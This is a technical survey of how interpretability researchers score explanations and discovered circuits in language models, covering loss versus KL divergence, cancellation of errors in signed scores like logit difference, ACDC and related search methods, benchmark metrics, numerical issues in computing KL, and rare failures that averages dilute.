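As in the example with inputs A and B, combining the original and scrubbed models' outputs improves on the original, and here averaging them halves the loss to 0.02. Training cannot make this improvement because the network has only one neuron, while the scrubbed model can access the squared terms separately. A fully trained network can therefore still have this kind of noise if it has too few neurons for its task.

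How much the noise objection matters depends on the model and the data. When the difference in loss and average KL are about equal, KL does not penalize an explanation for changes that leave the loss the same. The results for sparse autoencoders on base models and ordinary text fit this pattern, so the objection matters little there. It matters more for narrow tasks and for models with further training, but cancellation is also more likely to hide real errors in those cases.

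Noise is also a problem for researchers who test explanations by searching for the most damaging ablation. Suppose 100 unimportant components each add either +0.1 or −0.1 to the output at random. Together they have an average squared effect of 1. An adversary who can choose which components to switch off on each input could keep only the positive ones, which would add up to about 5, a squared effect of about 25. The explanation would score very badly because the adversary had turned harmless noise into a large error.

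One group of researchers avoids this by making the adversary choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. In the example, no fixed choice would have an average squared effect above 1 over many inputs. This gives a practical test for noise, because noise has no structure that the adversary can exploit with the same intervention across many inputs. However, the test might also miss a mechanism that matters on only a few inputs in the batch.

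Another proposal is to remove the noise from the model before explaining it. The researcher randomly perturbs the weights while keeping the average loss near a chosen level, somewhat above the original model's. The researcher hopes this will first remove mechanisms that reduce the loss only a little for their complexity, leaving a simpler model that an explanation can account for more fully. The researcher could then use KL to compare the explanation with this simpler model. But the procedure keeps whatever is most useful on the original data, so it could discard a mechanism that would be crucial on new data.

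### Choosing a measure to fit the question

With Redwood Research's method, researchers can choose which average to explain. In reply to the sin(x) example, one of the method's developers suggested using the distance from sin(x) instead of the loss on the labels.

This also works when the researcher does not know what function the network computes. The measure on each input can be the KL divergence from the original model's output to the output of the model being run. Its average is 0 for the original model and average KL for the altered model, so causal scrubbing can use average KL without changing the method.

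Causal scrubbing lets researchers replace the function to be explained with any other function that gives the same value on every input. This is a problem when the function measures distance from the original model, because the original model's distance from itself is always 0. Researchers could replace the whole calculation with the constant 0, which needs no explanation. Redwood Research points out that they could do the same with the loss of a model that performs perfectly. To avoid this, researchers have to base the hypothesis on the network's own structure and use the distance only to score the output.

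Researchers can also decide in advance to ignore certain differences. In the earlier three-answer example, the alteration swaps the probabilities of two wrong answers, giving a KL of 0.416 nats. A researcher who considers differences between wrong answers unimportant can add their probabilities together before calculating KL. Both models then give the correct answer 0.5 and the wrong answers 0.5 in total, so the divergence is 0. Differences on separate inputs still cannot cancel, because the researcher computes KL on each input and it is never negative.

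Merging answers this way does not help with the shared neuron, because there the interference changes the prediction itself. In that case, a researcher can report both measures. One of causal scrubbing's developers said that if an explanation does well on one measure and badly on all the others, it has probably been tailored to that measure.

A developer of the method later became much more pessimistic about this whole line of work, and argued that very faithful explanations are infeasible for anything beyond toy models. They recommended judging techniques that use a model's internals by how much they help with practical tasks. For example, if an explanation is meant to predict performance on new data, researchers can check its predictions on that data, which is a more direct test than measuring loss or KL on the original data. But this requires access to the new data, and explanations would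 be most valuable for situations that researchers cannot test in advance.

### The same dispute over sparse autoencoders

When Gurnee recommended KL for evaluating sparse autoencoders, a commenter questioned whether researchers want a reconstruction to preserve the probabilities of all tokens. A reconstruction that makes the correct token much less likely has probably lost something interesting, but if it changes only the probabilities of other tokens, the difference may be noise.

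The commenter was torn, however, because researchers may also want to explain a model's confident mistakes. Suppose the original model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and gives the correct answer and another wrong answer 0.05 each. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong answers, the loss stays at 3.0 nats, but the KL divergence is 2.46 nats. The reconstruction makes a different confident mistake from the original model, and that difference is hard to dismiss as noise.

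The reply was that KL is a good compromise because it mostly ignores changes to tokens to which the original model gave low probability. If the probability of a token rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, KL increases by less than 0.00001 nats, but the squared difference in log-probability for that token is 5.3, the same as for a tenfold change in the probability of a likely token. Because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, such changes could account for almost all of a measure based on squared differences in log-probability.

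This answers the objection only for unlikely tokens. Noise can also shift probability between likely ones, such as two words that would fit a sentence equally well, and those shifts count fully toward KL. According to the reply, researchers therefore need good baselines to establish how much KL to expect from noise. Gurnee's random points are one such baseline, although the result depends on how researchers choose the points.

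Zeng and colleagues defend their autoencoder's high KL with a version of the same argument. But the parts of the activation that their autoencoder discarded are harder to describe as noise, because they had been raising the model's loss. A component that consistently makes predictions worse is part of how the model behaves, and an explanation of the model's mistakes would have to include it.

### How much can an explanation leave out?

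Researchers who agree to use loss must still decide how much of it an explanation may fail to recover. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the few tokens before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurs in a large body of text. It achieves most of the reduction in loss that a large language model does. If a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats, an n-gram model 5 and a language model 3, the n-gram model recovers (10.8 − 5) / (10.8 − 3), or 74% of the loss.

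Nobody would accept a table of word counts as an explanation of how a language model works. The missing 26% includes nearly everything that makes the language model interesting, and even a transformer much smaller than GPT-1 has a lower loss than the n-gram model. Researchers therefore cannot assume that what an explanation leaves out is noise just because it accounts for a small share of the loss.

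Requiring an exact match would be unhelpful, since only a copy of the network could reproduce every rounding error and every quirk of its training data. It is more informative to run the model according to the explanation and compare its loss with the losses of weaker models. If its loss rises to that of a model several generations older, the explanation cannot account for the improvement since then, however high the percentage of the loss recovered.

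## Signed scores and KL divergence in the search for circuits

Researchers often use the same score to find a circuit as to test it. A search algorithm changes the circuit a little at a time and recomputes the score after each change to decide what to keep. If errors on different inputs can offset one another in the score, the search may settle on a circuit whose errors cancel out.

### The indirect object identification task

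The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the right answer is "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, averaged over many such prompts. In one test by Conmy and colleagues, GPT-2 small averaged 4.11. On a single prompt, that difference would make the right name about 61 times as probable as the wrong one (e^4.11 ≈ 61).

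Activations from corrupted prompts replace those outside the circuit. Each corrupted prompt names three different people. For example, Alice and Bob might go to the store and Charlie might buy the flowers. Such a prompt has the same structure as the original but no single right answer.

The circuit that people found by hand contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. A few of these, the negative name mover heads, make the right answer less likely. They are part of how the model works, but removing them raises the logit difference. A circuit can therefore score either higher or lower than the original model.

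### How ACDC removes edges

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts with the whole network and removes edges one at a time:

1. Choose a threshold, τ.
2. Start at the output and pick one of the edges that feed into it.
3. Replace the activation that this edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Leave all earlier removals in place.
4. Compute the average KL divergence from the original model's outputs to the altered model's. If it has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
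5. Repeat for the other edges into the same component, then move back through the network towards the input.

On 50 IOI prompts with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all of which belong to the circuit found by hand.

The threshold limits the rise in KL at each step, but not the total. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 80,581 edges in its graph, using a threshold of about 0.0006. The final circuit kept 2.6% of the edges and had an average KL of 0.50, almost 800 times the threshold.

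Changes in KL can also cancel within a step, even though KL itself cannot. Suppose earlier removals have left a divergence of 0.4 nats on each of two inputs, and removing another edge changes these values to 0.1 and 0.7. The average is still 0.4, so ACDC removes the edge even though it affects both inputs. The nonzero average still shows that the circuit differs from the original model, whereas offsetting changes in a signed score could bring the circuit's average back to exactly the original's.

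### Three ways to use the logit difference instead

Conmy and colleagues considered three alternatives to the KL rule in step 4:

- **Maximizing:** remove an edge if this lowers the average logit difference by less than τ.
- **Matching:** remove an edge if this widens the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the original model's by less than τ.
- **Limiting each change:** remove an edge if this changes the average logit difference by less than τ in either direction.

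The researchers found matching unstable, though it seems the natural choice for explaining a model. Their example is a modified early version of ACDC that maximized the logit difference. Within a single run, the subgraph's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against a target of 3.55.

When the score crosses the target, the matching rule reverses its verdict on the same edge. Suppose the target is 3.55, the threshold is 0.1, and one edge adds 0.5 to the logit difference while another subtracts 0.5:

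| Current score | Edge that adds 0.5 | Edge that subtracts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Keep | Remove |
| 5.0 | Remove | Keep |

At a score of 3.0, removing the helpful edge widens the gap from 0.55 to 1.05, so the algorithm keeps it. At 5.0, the same removal narrows the gap from 1.45 to 0.95, so the algorithm discards it. The circuit therefore depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm examines the edges. KL cannot overshoot its target in this way, because a perfect match gives the lowest possible value. Order can still matter with KL, and in one case it affected the researchers' results.

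On the IOI task, limiting each change worked much worse than using KL divergence, and worse even than maximizing the logit difference. The rule doesn't account for the original model's score, so many small changes in the same direction can add up.

Maximizing the logit difference causes a different problem, because the search removes any edge that lowers the score. Some of the resulting IOI circuits had logit differences above 15, far higher than the original model's, so they do the task more decisively than the model they are supposed to explain.

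The search also missed the negative name mover heads at every threshold. With KL divergence, ACDC did find them, because removing them changes the outputs. But this required a threshold of about 0.004, at which ACDC kept 443 edges, including many from heads outside the circuit found by hand.

### Agreement with circuits found by hand

Conmy and colleagues also tested which score leads to circuits like those people had already found, using IOI and two other tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and the score is the probability of years after 17 minus the probability of other years. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model fills in the right variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the score is a logit difference.

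For each task, they ran the search at many thresholds and recorded the share of the reference circuit's edges that it found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 if some threshold recovers the reference circuit perfectly.

They repeated this for two other algorithms. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The table gives the areas for edges, with activations from corrupted prompts as replacements. "Task score" means that the search maximized the logit or probability difference:

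| Algorithm | Measure | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC | Task score | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork Probing | KL | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Task score | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |
| HISP | KL | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| HISP | Task score | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.821 |

For ACDC, KL works much better than the task score on IOI and greater-than, but makes little difference on docstrings. HISP, by contrast, does slightly better with the task score on all three tasks, and Subnetwork Probing does so on two of them. HISP takes the absolute value of each component's estimated effect on each prompt before averaging, so opposite effects on different prompts cannot cancel in its rankings. This may be why a signed score does not harm its results.

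The kind of ablation can matter as much as the choice of score. When ACDC replaced activations with zeros on the IOI task, the area fell from 0.869 to 0.539 with KL and from 0.589 to 0.447 with the task score.

A search with a low area can still find a good circuit. ACDC's best-known result on the greater-than task is a circuit of 68 edges, all in the reference circuit. That run used the task score, whose area is only 0.461. The 68 edges are about a quarter of the 262 in the reference circuit, and the area also depends on how well the search finds the rest. The researchers also drew the curves pessimistically between the measured points, so an area below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than chance.

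### How good are the reference circuits?

The comparison assumes that the reference circuits are right, but researchers found them using the same kinds of task score that the experiment compares with KL. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. The IOI reference circuit has an average logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the original model, and an average KL of 0.44 nats.

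The docstring circuit shows the problem more clearly:

| Circuit | Edges | Average KL | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The reference circuit favours a wrong variable name on average. At the higher threshold, ACDC with KL finds a circuit very similar to the reference, so it also reproduces the model's behaviour poorly. The circuit found with the logit difference is closer to the original model on both measures, although it has more than twice as many edges.

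Miller and colleagues found another reason a search might differ from a reference circuit. One of Conmy and colleagues' test networks computes what proportion of the preceding characters are x's. An edge in its reference circuit carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the activation with one from another input leaves that information intact, so a search based on resampling can discard the edge. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so a search that used zeros would have to keep the edge. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the reference circuit and the search, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

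These results support using KL with ACDC, because the matching rule has a clear flaw and maximizing the signed score produces circuits that outperform the original model. The areas under the curves are weaker evidence that KL finds the true mechanism, and they don't show that KL suits every search algorithm.

### Searches that stop at a target score

A circuit that recovers 125% of the original model's logit difference matches the original model no better than one that recovers 75%. If the original model has a logit difference of 4, these circuits have differences of 5 and 3.

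Scores above 100% are common enough to affect which circuit researchers choose. The IOI circuit's discoverers obtained their 87% by replacing whole components with their mean activations. Miller and colleagues instead replaced the individual edges outside the circuit, and still distinguished between positions in the sentence. This test, which they consider the closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%. They suggest that the discoverers might have included different edges if they had seen scores like this.

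In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) made a target of 100% part of their search. They studied how four small language models detect mistakes in simple arithmetic. A typical prompt gives 16 as the sum of 5 and 8, followed by a question about whether the solution is valid. The researchers used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect on the logit difference, and ranked the edges by the size of that effect.

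For each of eight prompt templates, the search started with the 100 highest-ranked edges and added 20 at a time. At each step, it computed the percentage of the logit difference recovered on each of 1,000 pairs of prompts and averaged these percentages. It stopped as soon as the average was between 99% and 101%.

This rule can select a circuit because its errors offset one another. In the following invented example, the circuit does too well on half of the prompts and too badly on the other half:

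| Edges | First half of prompts | Second half of prompts | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110% | 30% | 70% | Continue |
| 120 | 130% | 50% | 90% | Continue |
| 140 | 145% | 55% | 100% | Stop |
| 400 | 98% | 96% | 97% | Would not pass |

The search stops at 140 edges, where the circuit is wrong by 45 percentage points on every prompt. The circuit with 400 edges is wrong by only 3 points on average, but it would fail the test even if the search reached it.

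The acceptable range is also so narrow that adding 20 edges can take the average from below 99% to above 101%. The search then continues until the average comes back into range, and each extra attempt is another chance for errors to cancel out.

Outliers can have the same effect. If a circuit recovers 90% on 999 prompts and 10,000% on one, the average is 99.9%, and the circuit passes. Bertolazzi and colleagues used only prompts that the model classified correctly, but such prompts can still have the near-zero logit differences that produce these extreme percentages.

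Their averages do not show whether errors offset one another in the circuits they found. If every prompt's score rose towards 100% at a similar rate, the stopping rule would work as intended. Their main finding also has separate support. They identified attention heads that check whether two numbers in the solution match, and altering a few of these heads greatly changed how well the models detected errors. The stopping rule casts more doubt on the exact size of the circuits and on which edges belong in them than on this finding. The circuits contained between 100 and 900 edges.

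A safer rule would stop the search when the average absolute gap on individual prompts falls below a limit. In the example, this rule would favour the circuit with 400 edges. An upper limit on average KL would also prevent errors on different prompts from offsetting one another.

### Scores in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 still rely on the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. They express each circuit's logit difference relative to the original model's, so a faithfulness of f = 1 means that the two are equal. They measure f for circuits of several sizes and combine the results in two ways:

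integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under the curve of f against circuit size

integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) = area between that curve and the line f = 1

A higher CPR is better, so a circuit scores higher if it outperforms the original model. CMD penalizes scores above or below 1, and its best value is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used both metrics, suggests using CPR to find components that help with a task and CMD to explain everything the model does on the task, including undesirable behaviour.

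CMD prevents only some cancellation. A score of 1.2 at one circuit size cannot offset a score of 0.8 at another, because CMD uses the absolute distance from 1 at each size. But f is a single number for each circuit, so errors on different prompts may have offset one another before CMD is computed. The circuit with 140 edges in the example above would have f = 1 and add nothing to CMD.

CMD can also penalize a method for finding components that work against the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method may rank such components highly because their effects are large, and that including them lowers a circuit's score. Suppose four components contribute +3, −2, +1.5 and +1.5 to a logit difference of 4. A circuit with the two largest effects, +3 and −2, has f = 0.25. A method that overlooked the negative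 component would choose +3 and +1.5, which gives f = 1.13. The second circuit scores better at this size even though it omits the component with the second-largest effect.

Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference because Zhang and Nanda had recommended it in 2024 on the basis of experiments. The sign of a change in logit difference also shows whether a component helps or hinders the right answer, whereas KL rises in both cases. Logit difference also suits gradient-based searches. KL is at its minimum of zero at the unaltered model, so its gradient there is zero for every edge and can't be used to rank them. A search can use KL only if it calculates the gradient somewhere else, such as on the corrupted prompt.

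More recent work uses a mix of measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports CMD when it compares methods on Llama 3.1. Wu and colleagues, who study why circuits vary between samples of prompts, use logit differences for tasks with a single right answer and probability differences for the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies similar variation and reports KL and a separate measure of circuit error.

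Makou and colleagues use KL both to decide which edges to remove and to choose the threshold. They tried 11 thresholds on each model and considered only those for which no other threshold gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL. Errors can't offset one another to produce a good KL score, but repeated runs on fresh samples of the same kind of prompt still produced different circuits.

### Problems that remain with KL

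Rounding can make a computed KL divergence negative, even though the true value never is. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a machine learning library. When two distributions are almost identical, KL is the tiny remainder after larger positive and negative terms cancel. Rounding errors in those terms can be larger than the remainder.

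They found that these errors affected 19–59% of edge scores for GPT-2 circuits. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the problem becomes severe when KL is around 0.00000006 or below. This is far smaller than the thresholds in Conmy and colleagues' experiments, so ACDC should remove most of the affected edges anyway. In 16-bit arithmetic, the problem becomes severe at around 0.0005, which is similar to some of Makou and colleagues' thresholds, so rounding could change which edges a search keeps.

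Setting negative values to zero hides the most obvious errors but leaves the inaccurate positive values. A better solution is to rewrite the formula:

KL(p‖q) = sum over y of (p × ln(p/q) − p + q)

The extra terms add up to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so they don't change the total. But each term is now zero or more, so the terms for different answers no longer cancel. Yang and colleagues use an equivalent formula and calculate the small differences inside each term more carefully. With their repaired code, the errors almost disappeared.

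Even when KL is computed accurately, a circuit with a lower average KL can give the original model's answer less often than one with a higher average KL. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components or edges, and checked whether the circuit with the lower average KL in each pair also did better on a separate set of prompts. On most tasks, doing better meant giving the same answer as the original model more often, including when that answer was wrong.

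They tested circuits from ACDC and three other search methods on four tasks, including IOI, using resampling ablation. The circuit with the lower KL divergence gave worse answers in 13.2–24.4% of pairs of circuits, depending on the method.

Some disagreement is reasonable because the two measures capture different things. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL of only 0.0008 but chooses the other answer. A circuit that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 chooses the same answer but has a KL of 0.49. The first circuit is better by KL, which seems defensible.

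Near-ties do not obviously explain the larger failures. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping components or edges in and out of known ones, without a search algorithm. With resampling, KL ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4–7.8% of pairs on the four tasks, with an average loss in performance of 1.2–4.0 percentage points. When they computed KL with zero ablation on the greater-than task, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. The final test still used resampling, which put KL with zero ablation at a disadvantage, but the result shows how strongly the ranking depends on the ablation.

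Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the components that remain in the circuit. One circuit may have a lower KL than another because it works better with these artificial inputs, rather than because it captures more of what the model normally does. In 100 cases chosen because KL was persistently lower for the worse circuit, restoring some of the original model's activations reversed the ranking in 96. Logit and probability differences also ranked worse circuits higher in these experiments, so returning to a signed score would not solve the problem.

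## Rare failures that an average KL divergence dilutes

An altered model can have a low average KL divergence from the original and still differ greatly from it on a few inputs. If the divergence is 1 nat on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, the average is 0.01 nats, the same as if it were 0.01 nats on every input. The average dilutes the large divergences because few inputs have them, whereas in cancellation, differences offset each other. For a given average, Markov's inequality limits how common inputs with large divergences can be.

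Dilution also affects the search for circuits. Suppose an edge matters on only 1% of prompts. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC would remove it even if doing so raised the divergence on each of those prompts by 5 nats, because the average would rise by only 0.05. A sample of 50 prompts also has a 61% chance of including none of the affected prompts.

### Agreement on the model's own mistakes

A model that does a task well makes few mistakes, so failing to reproduce them can barely raise a circuit's average KL divergence. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore scores circuits separately on the prompts that the original model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The researchers tested each circuit on all of these errors and on 10,000 of the other prompts. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right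 answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly.

They tested the manual circuit and three automated ones, which came from ACDC, EAP-IG (which ranks edges by gradients) and Edge Pruning (which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep). All three methods searched for circuits with a low KL divergence from the model's full output distribution, and none directly rewarded correct answers.

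| Circuit | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resampling | Error agreement, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

There are only two candidate names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer instead. With mean ablation, every circuit reproduces fewer than half of the errors, which is worse than chance. The circuits therefore usually give the right name on prompts where the model gives the wrong one, which means they leave out something that contributes to the model's errors.

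The problem barely shows up in overall averages. With mean ablation, the manual circuit recovers 95.6% of the model's average logit difference, measured from a fully ablated baseline, and agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of the model's errors.

With Li and Janson's optimal constants in place of the ablated activations, error agreement on IOI was still only 8.1–44.0%.

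### Rarity is only part of the cause

Dilution is not the whole explanation, because circuits often reproduce errors less well than right answers even when errors are common. In the docstring task, the original model is wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the manual circuit matches 77.1% of the model's right answers but only 35.8% of its wrong ones. The researchers also tested Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. Errors made up 38.4% of the examples they used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

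Another possible cause is that errors tend to be close calls, where a slight disturbance can change the top answer. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer where the gap between the model's top two candidates was the same to within 0.1 logits.

On IOI, close calls explain little of the gap between correct agreement and error agreement. The gap remained for all four circuits under all three kinds of ablation. For the manual circuit with mean ablation, correct agreement on the paired prompts was 94.9% and error agreement was 14.8%. The smallest gap was 21.6 percentage points, for EAP-IG with resampling.

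Close calls explain much more on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.1 8B. A circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of those that were as close a call as the errors, less than the 54.9% of errors it matched. On the easier questions of ARC-Easy, Gemma-2's circuits at three sizes still had gaps of 15.3–21.2 points. In a subtraction task, only 20 of the 56 errors could be paired with a suitable right answer, too few for a firm conclusion.

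With mean ablation, one docstring circuit found by EAP-IG matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers, and with resampling it matched 66.3% of both. Ablating with constants tuned to minimize KL raised agreement on right answers to 89.9% but lowered agreement on errors to 60.0%. So lowering the average KL can make a circuit match fewer of the model's errors, even when the model gets a third of the prompts wrong.

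A gap can also shrink because the circuit gets worse. Switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the manual docstring circuit's gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. The researchers therefore recommend reporting both rates, at several circuit sizes, along with the number of prompts behind each.

### Recovering the missing errors

Giving rare inputs more weight counters dilution, but it can make the circuit agree less with the model on common inputs. In a follow-up with ACDC on IOI, the researchers gave errors half of the total KL weight. At the error rate in the test prompts, each error counts as much as 112 other prompts. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over 100,000 prompts with that error rate, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers.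 Running the search on 500 errors and 500 right answers had a similar effect, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

Higher error agreement does not always mean a better explanation. Taking the replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong raised error agreement, but adding a constant to the wrong name's logit raised it at least as much. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't explain why the model fails on some prompts and succeeds on others.

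Adding components to the manual circuit worked much better. The researchers searched for attention heads to restore at particular positions in the prompt, such as the position of the repeated name. The search rewarded error agreement and penalized losing correct answers and adding components. It added 63 head-and-position pairs to the original 26, more than tripling the circuit's size.

On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the larger circuit raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.3% to 98.9%. It reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers. Extra size alone does not explain the gain, because random additions with the same structure reached only 17.3–41.3%. A general lean towards the wrong name does not explain it either, because adding a constant reached only 20.4% at the same correct agreement. Error agreement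 also rose under resampling, from 40.9% to 60.9%. The drop in correct agreement may be slightly larger than the first test showed, because on another 5,200 prompts it was 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 that the researchers had meant to allow.

The researchers then replaced what the added heads read from the word for the object being given, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Many of the model's mistakes therefore depend on which object is given and aren't just noise.

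### A million pairs of prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* had already found signs in 2024 that the object matters. The paper searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the original model. For each of three tasks, it paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence for all million pairs. It then repeated the test with pairs matched as in the circuits' original tests, where both IOI prompts, for example, had the same place and object. The table gives the results in nats.

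| Task | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The researchers defend the broad pairing on the grounds that the published account of the IOI circuit gives the place and object no role, so changing them should be harmless. Under this pairing, the mean for IOI is 5.15 nats and the median is 5.12, so the average alone shows that the circuit usually fails the test. The high maximum is therefore not a case of dilution.

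The matched pairs are a better example. The worst 1% of IOI pairs have divergences of at least 2.49 nats, but together they contribute only 0.03–0.04 nats to the mean of 0.59. In one of the worst, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The original model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit gives "Jacob" a much higher probability, and the divergence is 7.07 nats.

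Some of the largest divergences under the broad pairing probably come from information in the corrupted prompt, which Li and Janson call spoofing. In the worst IOI pair, Sean goes to a house with Tiffany and then gives a basketball to someone, and the original model answers "Tiffany". The circuit's top answer is "them", which would suit the corrupted prompt, where Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share one corrupted prompt, and the circuit tends to copy the variable name "file" from it. The maximum divergence therefore depends partly on how disruptive the worst replacement is.

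A large divergence doesn't always mean a different answer. In the ten greater-than pairs with the largest divergence, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's. These pairs combine a late year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01. Only 95 to 99 can follow 94, but anything from 02 to 99 can follow 01. If the original model spread its probability evenly over the first range and the circuit over the second, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0 nats.

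The researchers noticed that romantic objects often appeared in the worst IOI pairs, and speculated that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. When they grouped all the pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" had especially high divergences in the top percentiles. But four of the ten worst pairs involve a basketball, and the ten contain only six different ordinary prompts, so the evidence that the object matters is stronger than the evidence that romance does.

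### How many samples a percentile needs

The largest divergence in a sample is a lower limit on the true maximum, and it tends to rise as researchers test more inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects 1 input in 1,000, they need to test about 3,000 independently sampled inputs.

High percentiles are easier to estimate. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* gives a way to find a value that the true percentile probably does not exceed. To bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, a researcher can draw 1,049 independent samples and take the sixth-largest divergence. This value is too low only if five or fewer of the samples come from the true top 1%, when about ten should. The method always reads off a somewhat higher percentile of the sample than the one it bounds:

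| True percentile to bound | Percentile of the sample to use | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 99th | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 96th | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.95th | 99.9% | 31,236 |

The first row needs few samples because it uses a much higher percentile of the sample, which makes the bound loose. The samples must also be independent. A million pairs made from 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 corrupted prompts are not independent, so the researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, which gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

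A percentile can be zero even when rare failures raise the average. Suppose a circuit differs from GPT-2 small by 10 nats on every IOI prompt that the model gets wrong and matches it exactly on the rest. GPT-2 small gets 0.88% of the prompts wrong, so the 99th percentile would be 0 nats and the average would be 0.088 nats. The average over the worst 1% of prompts would be 8.8 nats.

### Worst-case scores

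Miller and colleagues recommend reporting a circuit's performance in both the average case and the worst case. The worst case alone is a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is overall. If one circuit differs from the model by 5 nats on one input in a million and another differs by 4.9 nats on every input, the second has the better worst-case score. In the discussion under *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a co-author of the post also expected a maximum to be less smooth than an average. A researcher could improve a hypothesis without changing the maximum if the correction doesn't affect the worst input.

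Scores on individual prompts can also be erratic. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, the relative error that Wu and colleagues measured was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 as they added more. They suggest giving each circuit size the worst score found at that size or any larger one, which removes misleadingly good results. On the prompts with the most extreme relative errors, the raw gaps tended, if anything, to be smaller than on other prompts, so raw gaps or KL are better than relative error for finding a circuit's worst inputs.

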